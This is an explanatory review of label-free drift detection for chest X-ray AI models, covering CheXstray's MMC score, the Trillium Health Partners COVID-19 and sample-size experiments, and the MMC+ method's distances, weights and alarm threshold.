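The side-view test is better evidence than the hard-scan test. Nobody picked the side views by their scores, and the weights came from a different kind of failure, so MMC could have missed the change. It detected the change and moved in the right direction at both steps.

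MMC was also only loosely tied to accuracy. The first four-point fall in MMC came with an AUROC loss of a little over 0.05, and the next four-point fall with a loss of about 0.10. A hospital that used the first loss to predict the second would have underestimated it by almost half.

It was also an easy case, since the side views arrived with correct metadata. A rule that rejects anything not marked frontal would have caught the first one on the day it came in. The researchers did not simulate the harder fault, a side view mislabeled as frontal in the metadata. According to Lungren and colleagues, the reference data contained no side views, which leaves the chi-squared statistic for view position undefined. How far MMC fell may therefore depend partly on how the code handles empty categories.

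### Children's X-rays without metadata

In the third test, the researchers checked whether CheXstray still works when a hospital has stripped the metadata from its scans. They computed MMC from only the latent numbers and the model's scores. They then used a public set of children's chest X-rays, which has labels for pneumonia but no dates or metadata. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, describe the set as 5,856 frontal images of children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Of these, 4,273 show pneumonia.

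From the first date, the stream had three children's scans for every Spanish one. At the second date, the Spanish scans stopped. The make-up of the stream shows that patient age was far from the only thing that changed.

| Stage | Share of scans from Guangzhou | Share of scans with pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first date | 0% | 3% |
| Three children's scans to one Spanish | 75% | 56% |
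| Children's scans only | 100% | 73% |

The researchers had to measure accuracy by the AUROC for pneumonia alone, which is noisy because an average window of the undisturbed stream contains only about 31 images with pneumonia. Even without simulated drift, this AUROC varied between roughly 0.7 and 0.9, as wide a swing as side views caused in the averaged AUROC. Soin and colleagues do not discuss whether MMC followed these swings. After the children's scans were added, the AUROC dropped and stayed below that of the undisturbed stream. MMC fell at both dates, and at the first it fell much further than the loss of accuracy would suggest.

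Their explanation is that pneumonia in these children looks enough like pneumonia in the Spanish patients for the network to recognise it, while the images as a whole look very different. That fits how MMC works, because 128 of its 138 remaining signals describe appearance. But the AUROC could also have stayed up for another reason. While the two sources were mixed, nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Guangzhou and about 54% of the healthy scans came from Spain. More than half of the comparisons behind the AUROC therefore paired a sick child in China with a healthy patient in Spain. The network could get these right or wrong by reacting to differences between the two hospitals' images rather than to pneumonia, so the AUROC at this stage is hard to interpret.

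The Guangzhou images may also be unusually easy. Yao and colleagues argue that the set is too clean, with regular framing and obvious abnormalities. A standard network that did well on such images fell from about 80% to 50% when they tested it on ordinary children's X-rays from a hospital in Hainan. An unselected stream of children's scans might have lowered the Spanish network's accuracy more, bringing it closer to what MMC indicated.

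Soin and colleagues consider the large fall in MMC desirable. They argue that regulators have typically not cleared AI models for use on children, so an influx of young patients should raise an alarm whether or not the model performs well on them. They are right in this case, because a hospital needs to know when a model is being used on scans it is not approved for, and a good AUROC on one public dataset would not make that use acceptable.

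The reply weakens CheXstray's other claim for MMC, that it is a strong proxy for accuracy. If the score can drop sharply while the model still works, a drop alone doesn't show that the model has got worse. This matters because CheXstray recommends that a hospital ideally pause a model whose data have drifted significantly until staff have audited it. Pausing makes sense when the drift comes from children's scans, but after a harmless change of scanner it would switch off a working model. The test on children's scans doesn't show how to tell the two cases apart from the score.

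### Plots, but no correlation coefficient

Soin and colleagues describe MMC as correlated with AUROC but report no correlation coefficient for any of the three tests. Their evidence is a set of plots with the two curves one above the other, plus approximate values they read off for the side views. They also set no alarm threshold, so they don't report how many days an alarm would have taken or how often there would have been false alarms.

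A correlation coefficient would have been less informative than it sounds. The researchers changed the stream abruptly on a known date and computed both curves on the same 30-day windows, so the two were bound to move together over the following month. In the side-view test, a year of daily points contains only three conditions (frontal views, a mixture, and side views only), and almost any two quantities that both get worse at each step would be highly correlated. A correlation across many separate drifts of different kinds and sizes, including some harmless ones, would be more informative.

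Soin and colleagues plot the unweighted score, MMC₀, only for the hard scans, where the weights had an advantage because they were fitted to the same kind of failure. They do not compare the weighted and unweighted scores on the side views or the children's scans. This leaves open whether the weights help or hurt with failures they were not fitted to, which is the more useful question for a hospital.

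The drifts were also very large. One test removed all the frontal views, and another changed the patients within a day from a Spanish hospital's usual mix to three-quarters small children from China. Much of the drift hospitals worry about is slow or partial, such as when one of four scanners gets a software update, though sudden faults like a broken filter also happen. The tests provide little evidence of whether MMC would detect slow or partial drift.

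Soin and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They suspect that heavy curation, rather than an absence of drift in the hospital's data, kept the undisturbed stream stable, and they say that a real sequence of labelled exams would have been a more realistic baseline. Public data also gave them little clinical context about the patients. They did not test the arrival of a new disease, changes in protocols or equipment, CT or MRI, or tasks such as outlining organs or predicting outcomes.

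Merkow and colleagues, several of whom had worked on CheXstray, later wrote that its strong correlation with performance was found under artificial drift and that real data had turned out to be more complex. They added that a hospital relying on a score like MMC alone may not be monitoring performance effectively.

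## Trillium Health Partners: COVID-19 drift and the effect of sample size

Chest X-rays in many hospitals changed within weeks in early 2020, so researchers could study a large drift without simulating it. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested three label-free detectors on this change at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They also simulated drifts of different sizes to find out how many X-rays a detector needs.

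The data are 239,235 frontal X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020, or about 131 a day. The researchers started with 527,887 images and removed side views, exams with incomplete metadata or reports, and all but the last frontal image of each exam. They also kept only images from the ten most common imaging devices, which had taken about 98% of the images. These exclusions make the comparisons cleaner but also remove drift that a hospital would want to catch, such as misrouted side views or the first scans from a new machine.

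Kore and colleagues monitored a DenseNet-121 that scores 14 findings, the same type of network that CheXstray's developers monitored. They took it from TorchXRayVision, a public library of chest X-ray models, and trained it further on 10,000 Trillium scans from early 2016. For the ground truth, they ran CheXpert, a program that extracts findings from text, on the radiologists' reports. In *Trillium Health Partners Adult Posteroanterior Chest Radiograph External Test Set (2016–2020)*, Ahluwalia, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) compared CheXpert with manual labels on 502 Trillium reports and found it 94% accurate. CheXpert's mistakes were concentrated in descriptions of the heart and the middle of the chest.

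### Three detectors and one test

The image-based detector uses an autoencoder to turn each X-ray into an embedding of 512 numbers. CheXstray's developers trained their own autoencoder on local images, but Kore and colleagues used one from TorchXRayVision that was pretrained on four public datasets.

The output-based detector uses only the model's 14 scores, so a hospital can monitor a commercial product without access to its internal workings. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) designed the method, called black box shift detection, for prevalence shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. An outbreak of pneumonia, for example, produces more high pneumonia scores. The method works even if the model is biased or inaccurate, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. A confusion matrix is a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true finding,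 and "invertible" means that two different mixes of disease never lead to the same mix of answers.

The combined detector rescales the two lists separately and joins them into one list of 526 numbers per X-ray.

All three detectors compare the reference set with recent scans using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The test needs a measure of how alike two scans are. Kore and colleagues follow Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, who compared drift detectors on small pictures of digits and everyday objects and defined the similarity of two lists of numbers a and b as

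k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ).

Identical scans have a similarity of 1, and the value approaches 0 as the lists move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and Rabanser and colleagues set it to the median distance between scans. If x and x′ are two different reference scans and y and y′ are two different recent scans, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

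If the two sets come from the same distribution, a recent scan resembles a reference scan as much as it resembles another recent one, and MMD² is close to 0. If the average similarity is instead 0.60 within the reference set, 0.62 within the recent set and 0.58 between the sets, then MMD² = 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06.

A permutation test shows whether an MMD² of 0.06 is larger than chance would produce. The software pools all the scans, splits them at random into two new sets, and computes MMD² again. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD² at least as large as the original. Kore and colleagues count a p-value below 0.05 as drift.

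MMD compares all 526 numbers at once, so it can detect a change in how they relate to each other, which separate K–S tests can miss. But it takes more computing time because it needs the similarity of every pair of scans, and two sets of 4,000 scans contain about 32 million pairs.

### The first COVID-19 wave

In the COVID-19 test, the researchers drew 500 scans from a recent 30-day period and 500 from an earlier 30-day period, leaving 30 days between the two. When a period had fewer than 500 scans, as happened when patients stayed away at the start of the pandemic, they lengthened it until it had enough.

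The combined detector's p-value dropped below 0.05 after the first wave began, and the detector also detected the end of the wave. Both detections came late, though Kore and colleagues do not quantify the delay. Some delay is unavoidable with 30-day periods, and longer periods add to it. The average AUROC over the 14 findings barely changed throughout.

Trillium's test compared two periods that both moved forward in time, so it had no fixed reference set. Suppose the X-rays had changed overnight on 15 March 2020 and never changed back. From 13 April, the recent period would have contained only changed scans. Changed scans would have started entering the earlier period on 14 May, and from 12 June both periods would have contained only changed scans. The alarm would then have stopped even though the X-rays had not returned to normal. A moving comparison is good at marking the start and end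 of a sudden event, but it can miss slow changes.

COVID-19 also made cloudy patches in both lungs common while reducing hospital visits by patients with other illnesses. Either change could have triggered the alarm, and Kore and colleagues say that both were obvious to radiologists at the time. The test therefore shows that the detector can register a very large drift, but the hospital did not need software to notice this one.

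The false-alarm rate is also unclear. The researchers did not correct for repeated testing, so with a limit of 0.05, about one test in 20 would raise a false alarm even if nothing had changed. The same kind of test raised frequent false alarms when Merkow and colleagues ran it at Massachusetts General Hospital.

A later study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), used health records from seven Toronto-area hospitals, two of them Trillium sites, and applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital. A 14-day rolling window showed drift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Because the drift lasted a few weeks, the test did not detect it when months of pandemic data were pooled into one period.

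### Why the average AUROC barely moved

If the AUROC for one of the 14 findings drops from 0.85 to 0.71 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.01.

Kore and colleagues looked for this effect by raising the share of patients from one hospital site and recomputing several measures of accuracy. All the averages changed by less than 3%. The average AUROC and the average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it flags), changed least. Averages of simpler measures, such as precision, changed somewhat more, and the F1 scores of single findings changed most.

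Watching 14 separate curves is hard, however, and Kore and colleagues describe them as very noisy. F1 also rises when a finding becomes more common. For a model that flags 90% of pneumonia cases and 10% of other patients, F1 is 0.26 when 2% of patients have pneumonia and 0.64 when 10% do, so two sites can differ in F1 only because pneumonia is more common at one of them.

### Some patient groups are easier to detect than others

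For the simulated drifts, the researchers built a source set with the hospital's usual mix of patients and a target set in which they replaced some of the scans with scans from a single group. They call the replaced share the enrichment. For example, in a target set of 4,000 scans with a 10% enrichment of men, 3,600 scans have the usual mix and 400 are of men. The researchers raised the enrichment in steps from 5% to 50% and repeated each step ten times.

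The combined detector was usually the most sensitive of the three, with the output-based detector close behind. Sensitivity differed greatly between patient groups. The combined detector picked up a 5% enrichment of patients aged 18 to 35, but it picked up enrichment of inpatients or of patients aged 65 or over only at about 30%.

These percentages exaggerate the difference, because replacing scans changes the mix less when the group is already large. At Trillium, 62% of patients were 65 or over, so about 62 of every 100 added older patients replaced someone who was also 65 or over. The table shows the group's share of the scans after each enrichment.

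| Group | Usual share | Enrichment needed for an alarm | Share after enrichment | Increase in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18 to 35 | 6% | 5% | 11% | 5 |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 70% | 13 |
| Aged 65 or over | 62% | 30% | 73% | 11 |

Measured this way, the detector needed a little over twice as large a change for older patients as for younger ones, instead of six times. The remaining gap presumably comes from how different the groups' X-rays look. Appearance must matter, because the detector was better at noticing extra inpatients than extra outpatients, even though enrichment raises the share of outpatients (normally 19%) almost twice as fast. Kore and colleagues say they do not know why. Inpatients' X-rays often show tubes and lines and a patient who is lying down, which may make them easier to tell apart.

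At Trillium, the share of X-rays from patients aged 65 or over could rise from 62% to almost 73% before the alarm sounded. The researchers see a hint of unfairness in this, since a monitor that is slow to detect an increase in older patients protects them less.

### 500 images against 4,000

To test the effect of sample size, Kore and colleagues raised the share of men and ran the combined detector on sets of different sizes. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1 at any level of enrichment. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 only at 40% enrichment. If half of the patients are normally men, men had to make up 70% of the scans before the detector raised an alarm.

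The two results are consistent. MMD grows in proportion to the share of scans that come from a different group, while its random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of scans. The smallest detectable enrichment should therefore be about 2.8 times larger with 500 images than with 4,000. Since it was 40% with 4,000 images, it would be about 113% with 500 by this rough rule. Enrichment can't exceed 100%, so with 500 images the detector would probably have missed even a complete switch to male patients.

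The COVID-19 test raised an alarm with only 500 images, so the pandemic must have changed the X-rays far more than a change in the share of men does. About 3,900 scans were available in a normal 30-day period at Trillium, so the test could have used many more.

How long a hospital needs to collect 4,000 X-rays depends on its size.

| X-rays a day | Days to collect 500 | Days to collect 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
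| 40 | 13 | 100 |
| 150 | 4 | 27 |
| 500 | 1 | 8 |

A large hospital fills the detection window with new scans in just over a week. A hospital that takes 40 X-rays a day would need 100 days. If its scans changed on 1 July, the window would not be full of changed scans until 8 October, and the model would have processed 4,000 of them by then. An alarm can come sooner if the change is large, but a small change may not raise one even after 100 days. For rarer exams, such as heart MRI, the wait would be much longer.

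Sample size also mattered in a study of retinal images. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a second neural network to tell reference images from recent ones. If it does better than chance on images it has not seen, the data have drifted. With 500 training images and 500 test images, the network always detected changes in image quality or in the share of patients with other diseases. Even with 30,000 training images, it detected only 79% of changes in the proportion of men and women. The study's two other methods, one of which used a version of MMD, did not reliably detect that change.

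But a hospital can easily detect a change in the proportion of male patients without analysing images, because DICOM metadata usually record each patient's sex. If half of patients are normally men, the share in a sample of 500 typically varies by chance by only about two percentage points, so a rise to 70% would be unmistakable. Even 50 patients would probably be enough. The 4,000-image requirement applies to changes that a detector has to infer from the X-rays or the scores.

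The number of images needed to detect drift also depends on the statistical test. Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in pictures of digits and everyday objects. With 1,000 new images, separate K–S tests on a classifier's scores detected 70% of the shifts, and MMD on the same scores detected 50%. Kore and colleagues list not trying K–S tests as a limitation. Their output-based detector might have needed fewer images with a different test, although the results from Rabanser and colleagues may not carry over to X-rays.

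The scores also have to contain information about the shift. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, K–S tests on a model's scores caught fewer than 5% of shifts in patients' sex on chest X-rays, while comparing image embeddings worked better. The models in that study looked only for pneumonia, whereas Trillium's scored 14 findings, which may explain why Trillium's output-based detector did nearly as well as the combined one.

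### Does drift matter if accuracy has not changed?

Kore and colleagues conclude that measuring performance is a poor way to detect drift, though they acknowledge that this is to be expected because it is not meant for that purpose. A sceptic could object that the same result shows the detector raising an alarm while the model was working normally. The researchers reply by listing situations in which they think drift detection helps.

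| Situation | What drift detection adds |
| --- | --- |
| Ground truth arrives late or costs too much to collect regularly | A signal that it is time to measure accuracy again |
| Ground truth arrives on time and accuracy changes | Help in finding the cause, but no extra safety |
| Accuracy looks stable, and people label a sample of scans by hand | A warning that the sample may no longer represent the patients |
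| Accuracy looks stable, and software produces the labels | A warning that the labels themselves may have become unreliable |
| Accuracy is stable and the labels are perfect | A better understanding of the model, but no extra safety |

The case for drift detection is strongest when labels are late or expensive. Kore and colleagues illustrate unrepresentative sampling with a hospital that will not use a tool if more than 10% of its alerts are false. Each month, staff check 90 alerts for men, of which 7 are false, and 10 for women, of which 2 are false, so the false share is 9%. If the population then changes so that 90% of the alerts are for women, the sample still gives 9%, but the real figure is about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23% because it divides the false alerts by the correct ones instead of by all alerts.) An alarm would help, but so would drawing the sample at random each month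 instead of always checking 90 alerts for men and 10 for women.

The warning about labels from software also applies to the Trillium study. Its AUROC depends on labels that a program extracts from radiology reports, and radiologists may have described lungs differently once COVID-19 arrived. The 14 findings also do not include COVID-19, so a stable AUROC shows that the model still ranked those findings about as well as before, but not whether it was useful for patients with the new disease. In this case the researchers are right that a stable average was not enough reason to leave the model unchecked.

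Their argument does not make an alarm evidence of harm, however. In the more recent *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the numbers inside two public chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision in a way that the final layer ignores. All 18 outputs stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places, so the change could not have affected any patient. MMD on the models' internal image features raised an alarm in all six tests, while MMD on the scores raised none. No real scanner would produce exactly this change, but the result shows that an alarm based on image features can go off when the model's answers are the same.

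They also distorted X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The feature-based monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score-based one in 52%. The change in the models' average scores best predicted how much worse their probabilities became, while the image features better predicted losses in AUROC. A hospital that uses a combined detector like Trillium's would therefore learn more by also running the feature-based and score-based tests separately. If only the feature-based test raises an alarm, the sensible first step is to check the scanners and the image processing. If the scores have also changed, it is more urgent to have a radiologist review a sample of recent cases.

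## MMC+: distances, uncertainty ranges and a pretrained image encoder

Trillium's detectors reported p-values, which depend on both the size of a change and the number of scans. MMC+, the successor to CheXstray's score, separates the two by reporting a distance, which measures how much the scans have changed, and a range around it, which widens when there are few scans. Merkow and colleagues first described MMC+ in October 2024. Their newest version, from July 2026, keeps the same distances but changes the range, the weights and how they choose an alarm threshold.

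The researchers use a 30-day detection window with a one-day stride. Their reference set is 14,936 chest X-rays taken at Massachusetts General Hospital from October to December 2019, or about 4,900 per 30 days.

### Hellinger distance for categories

For categories such as scanner model, MMC+ replaces CheXstray's chi-squared statistic, which is undefined when a new model appears, with the Hellinger distance. If p_k is the share of reference scans in category k and q_k is the share in the detection window, then

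H = √( ½ Σ_k (√p_k − √q_k)² ).

H is 0 when the shares match and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. Suppose the reference set has 80% back-to-front views and 20% front-to-back views, and the window has 60% and 40%. The square roots are 0.894 and 0.447 for the reference set, and 0.775 and 0.632 for the window. The squared differences are 0.0144 and 0.0343, which add up to 0.0487, so H = √(0.0487 / 2) = 0.156.

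The formula never divides by a share, so it can handle an empty category. If two scanners each took half the reference scans, and a new scanner model then takes 10% of the scans, H is 0.23. This is larger than in the view-position example, even though fewer scans changed category, because taking square roots gives more weight to small shares.

The Hellinger distance treats all categories as equally different, so a new version of the same scanner counts as much as a scanner from another manufacturer. A new spelling of the manufacturer's name on every scan would therefore raise H to 1.

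### Wasserstein distance for continuous values

For ages, exposure settings, embeddings and model scores, MMC+ replaces the K–S statistic with the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Imagine the reference scans as piles of earth and the window's scans as holes of the same total size. The distance is the least work needed to fill the holes, where work means the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. For reference values p_1 to p_N and window values q_1 to q_M,

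W(P, Q) = min over γ of Σ_i Σ_j γ_ij ‖p_i − q_j‖,

with Σ_j γ_ij = 1/N for every i, Σ_i γ_ij = 1/M for every j, and γ_ij ≥ 0.

Here γ_ij is the amount of earth moved from reference scan i to window scan j. Each row of γ must sum to 1/N because the N reference scans hold equal shares of the earth, and each column must sum to 1/M because the M window scans must receive equal shares.

For example, suppose two reference patients are aged 50 and 60 and two recent patients are aged 55 and 80. Matching 50 with 55 and 60 with 80 gives an average difference of (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5 years. Matching 50 with 80 and 60 with 55 gives (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5 years. The distance is the smaller average, 12.5 years.

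The Wasserstein distance also differs between the two rises in tube current that had the same K–S value. It is 1 for a rise from 200 to 201 and 200 for a rise from 200 to 400.

The Wasserstein distance also works on several numbers at once. Suppose a model gives each scan a score for pneumonia and one for fluid around the lungs. In the reference set, half the scans score 0.1 on both and half score 0.9 on both. In the window, half score 0.1 for pneumonia and 0.9 for fluid, and the other half score 0.9 for pneumonia and 0.1 for fluid. Each score has the same distribution as in the reference set, so separate K–S tests give 0. The Wasserstein distance on the pairs is 0.8, because every scan has to change one of its scores by that much.

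MMC+ now computes one distance for the whole image embedding and another for the model's nine scores together. It still compares the metadata fields one at a time, so a change in how two fields are related, such as age and position, could show up only in the embedding or the scores.

The Wasserstein distance is more sensitive than K–S to a few extreme values. If the normal exposure is 4,000 microampere-seconds and a fault makes 1% of the files show 4,000,000, the K–S statistic would be at most 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance would be about 40,000. Its normal value at Massachusetts General is 43, with a standard deviation of 24. MMC+ gives exposure a small weight, but this error would still add almost 9 points to the score, and the alarm threshold is 10. A hospital would want to detect such a fault without mistaking it for a change in its patients.

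### Subtracting the distance that chance produces

Two random samples of patients from the same hospital differ, so the measured distance between them is above zero even without drift. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, explain that this error shrinks very slowly when each item consists of many numbers. In the worst case, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of items and d the number of values per item. At that rate, doubling the number of scans would reduce the error for MMC+'s 1,024-value embedding by less than 0.1%. Real embeddings vary in far fewer independent ways, so the error can shrink faster, but a hospital still cannot expect to remove it by collecting more scans.

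MMC+ estimates the error and subtracts it. For each signal and each detection window W, the software follows these steps:

1. Draw a random set U from the reference set, with as many scans as W and no scan more than once.
2. Draw a second random set V of the same size in the same way.
3. Compute the distance D(U, W), which contains both drift and chance, and the distance D(U, V), which contains only chance.
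4. Record the difference d = D(U, W) − D(U, V).
5. Repeat the first four steps 20 times, then take the mean of the 20 differences as the estimated distance.

Suppose D(U, W) is 0.30 and D(U, V) is 0.25 in the first round, so d is 0.05. If five rounds give 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05, the estimate is 0.05. The October 2024 version reports the range from minimum to maximum, here 0.04 to 0.06. The July 2026 version uses the mean plus or minus three standard deviations, which is about 0.03 to 0.07. Adding rounds tends to widen the older range but not the newer one. With 20 rounds of results that follow a bell curve, the newer range is about 60% wider than the older one.

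This fixes the flaw in CheXstray's resampling, which drew 2,500 scans from every window and so made small windows look as if they had drifted. In MMC+, a month with only 150 scans has a large D(U, W) by chance, but D(U, V) is also computed from sets of 150 and is about as large. The difference between the two distances stays near zero, and the uncertainty range widens.

The software redraws U and V in every round but keeps W the same, so the range doesn't reflect chance differences in which patients the hospital saw that month. If they were unusually old, all 20 rounds will contain the same old patients. The range for the whole score is wider than necessary because it adds up the upper ends of all the signals' ranges, as if every signal were at its highest at once.

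Papp and Sherlock prove that the corrected difference is, on average, no larger than the true distance. MMC+ should therefore understate drift more often than overstate it. Their proof requires U and V to be independent, but two draws from the same reference set can include the same scans.

This overlap is one reason the reference set must be larger than any window. If the two were the same size, U and V would both be the entire reference set. D(U, V) would be zero, so there would be no correction. All 20 rounds would also give the same answer, so the range would have zero width. If the window were larger than the reference set, the software could not draw U without repeating scans.

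Merkow and colleagues require only that the reference set be larger than every window, but a small margin is not enough. With a window of 4,900 scans and a reference set of 14,936, about a third of the scans in U will also be in V. A shared scan is at zero distance from itself, so D(U, V) comes out too small and the corrected distance too large. Choosing V only from the scans left after drawing U would prevent this, but the reference set would then have to be at least twice the size of the largest window.

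MMC+ next converts each distance into standard deviations above its normal value, as CheXstray did. To find the normal values, it slides a 30-day window through the reference set and compares the scans in each window with the rest of the set. CheXstray did not exclude the window's own scans from this comparison. Excluding them matters more at Massachusetts General, where a window is a third of the reference set instead of a twelfth.

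Three months give 63 window positions but only about three separate months of data, all from the same autumn and early winter. The standard deviations are therefore rough, and they do not show what is normal in July. U and V also overlap more when the software computes the normal values, because it draws both sets from the remaining two months. About half of U is then also in V, compared with about a third during monitoring. Unless the software prevents the overlap, the normal value will be too high for the later comparisons, which would hide some drift.

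### A fixed encoder instead of a locally trained one

CheXstray's developers trained their own autoencoder on Spanish X-rays, and a hospital using CheXstray would have to do the same with its own images. Merkow and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computing and data preparation at every site, and that each type of scan may need its own network. They also think the autoencoder's 128-number summary was too limited to describe medical images well.

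MMC+ uses MedImageInsight, a pretrained network that stays fixed, to turn each image into 1,024 numbers. *MedImageInsight* (Codella, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an image encoder with 360 million parameters. Its training data were about 3.8 million images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, photographs of skin and microscope slides, each paired with a text or a label. A second network turns the text or label into numbers, and training brings the two lists of numbers closer together when an image and a text match. The encoder learns to keep what helps connect an image with its description, whereas an autoencoder keeps what helps rebuild the pixels.

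The encoder's embeddings contain a lot of medical information. In a test on 8,842 chest X-rays from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the researchers diagnosed each image using only the labels of the images with the most similar embeddings. The average AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.839 for the best of the three other encoders they tried. They call the evaluation independent, although three of them work at that university.

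That result does not show that the embedding captures every change that could harm another model. In microscope images of tissue, the choice of encoder greatly affects how large a change appears to be. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) used six encoders to compare their own breast-tissue slides with a public collection. They measured the Fréchet distance, which is the squared Wasserstein distance between Gaussian distributions fitted to the two sets of embeddings. To put the encoders on a common scale, they divided each encoder's distance by the distance it gave between two halves of their own collection.

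| Encoders | Distance to the public collection, as a multiple of the distance between two halves of one collection |
| --- | --- |
| CONCH, Phikon-v2, Inception-v3 | 16 to 17 |
| UNI2-h, Virchow2, Prov-GigaPath | 7 to 8 |

UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath are the largest encoders in the comparison, trained on hundreds of millions of images or more. Bhat and colleagues conclude that these three understate drift. Inception-v3, trained only on everyday photographs, showed the difference about twice as strongly.

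They did not test MedImageInsight, and it is hard to guess which group it would belong to. It is a large general encoder, but it learned from images paired with text, as did CONCH, the most sensitive of the six. MMC+'s division by a normal standard deviation should cancel differences in scale between encoders, but it can't recover a change that the embeddings don't capture. Before relying on the monitor, a hospital could check the encoder's sensitivity by blurring or brightening some of its own reference scans and measuring how far the embeddings move.

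The fixed encoder also makes an alarm harder to explain. MMC+ calculates one Wasserstein distance for all 1,024 numbers, so a rise shows that images look different but not which finding, if any, is involved. CheXstray had a separate statistic for each latent number, and its autoencoder included a decoder that could in principle draw what a change in that number looks like. With MMC+, someone has to look at the scans. The γ values from the distance calculation could help choose which ones, because they show which recent scans are furthest from the reference scans they were matched with.

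An alarm about image appearance may also have little to do with the monitored model's answers. When Badea and colleagues distorted chest X-rays, typically about 87% of the change in the models' internal features, measured as squared distance, was in directions that the final layer ignores. MedImageInsight is a separate network from the monitored model, so its embedding is even less closely tied to that model's answers.

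The 2024 version claims that MedImageInsight adapts to new hospitals without retraining. The 2026 version still says this about the encoder but adds that each hospital has to choose its own reference set and recompute the weights. The encoder's training data included 731 chest X-rays from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that Massachusetts General belongs to. These are a tiny share of the total, but they mean that the study did not test MMC+ on a hospital group that was new to the encoder. Almost half of the training items are proprietary, so other hospitals cannot check whether their own images are among them.

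Microsoft staff developed both the encoder and the monitor. Matthew Lungren and Ivan Tarapov co-wrote both papers, and two of their MMC+ co-authors also work at Microsoft. The company has a pending US patent application covering parts of the monitoring method. The MedImageInsight weights and the MMC+ code are public, so researchers without a commercial interest could compare the encoder with others on the same stream of scans.

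### How MMC+ weights its components

The score is a weighted sum,

MMC+ = Σ_c α_c (ψ_c − ζ_c) / η_c,

where ψ_c is the corrected distance for component c, ζ_c and η_c are its normal mean and standard deviation, and α_c is its weight. In the 2024 version, every weight is the size of the correlation between that component's distance and the model's AUROC across the reference windows, as in CheXstray. In the 2026 version, the weights sum to one, and image appearance, model output and metadata get a third each. Only the metadata third still depends on correlations with AUROC, which divide it among 17 fields.

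Weighting the three components equally keeps appearance from dominating the score just because an encoder produces many numbers, as it could in CheXstray with its 128 separate latent signals. Fewer weights also have to be set using labels, and the hospital can set the metadata weights by hand if it prefers. But the equal weighting is a convention, and Merkow and colleagues give no evidence that the three components are equally informative about accuracy.

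Some of the weights within the metadata third are odd.

| Metadata field | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Bits stored per pixel | 0.0458 |
| Whether low pixel values mean black or white | 0.0434 |
| Number of pixel rows | 0.0394 |
| Scanner manufacturer | 0.0271 |
| Patient age | 0.0015 |
| View position | 0.0008 |

Five fields that describe only how the file stores the image make up more than half of the metadata weight. Bits per pixel has 57 times the weight of view position, although Merkow and colleagues explain that the heart looks larger in front-to-back views, which makes an enlarged heart harder to judge.

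The likely reason is that the weights come from three ordinary months. If view position hardly changed in that time, it could not have shown a relationship with accuracy, even if a real change would reveal a strong one. With only three months, a few of the 17 fields will also follow AUROC closely by chance. CheXstray added hard scans to some reference windows to try to avoid this, but that caused other problems.

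Merkow and colleagues argue that a field with a weak or curved relationship to accuracy gets too little weight, which is better than getting the wrong weight. They suggest using rank correlation where curved relationships are a concern, but this would not help with a field that did not change during the reference period. A hospital could set a sensible weight for view position by hand, since radiologists already know that it matters.

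### Where the threshold of 10 comes from

In the 2024 version of MMC+, the researchers observed that the model's accuracy was steadier when the score was below 10, but they found this threshold from the same results it was meant to help interpret. The 2026 version derives the threshold of 10 from the reference set alone.

The reference set contains no examples of drift, so it cannot show how high the score rises when something goes wrong. It can only show what is normal. Cantelli's inequality sets a limit on how often a quantity with a known mean and standard deviation goes far above its mean, whatever the shape of its distribution. The probability of being at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1 / (1 + k²). If a hospital accepts a false alarm in at most a share p of its windows, then setting 1 / (1 + k²) = p gives

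k = √((1 − p) / p).

For p = 0.01, k = √99 = 9.95, which the researchers round to 10. This value applies directly to MMC+ because its score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of at most 1 in normal periods. Each standardised component has a standard deviation of 1, and a weighted average of the components can't have a larger one if the weights sum to one. This argument would fail with the 2024 weights, which did not have to sum to one. A score of 10 also represents different amounts of drift in the older and newer versions.

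The threshold depends heavily on refusing to assume a shape for the distribution.

| Accepted false alarms per window | Threshold from Cantelli's inequality | Threshold if normal scores followed a bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.3 |

If normal scores are close to bell-shaped, a threshold of 10 will almost never cause a false alarm, but a score of 6 won't trigger an alarm either, even though it would be very unusual. Merkow and colleagues note that hospitals may choose a different p to suit the number of audits they can handle. The limit on false alarms holds only if the reference period shows how much the score normally varies. If the true standard deviation over a full year were three times the value estimated from one autumn, the guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 10 would be about 8% instead of 1%.

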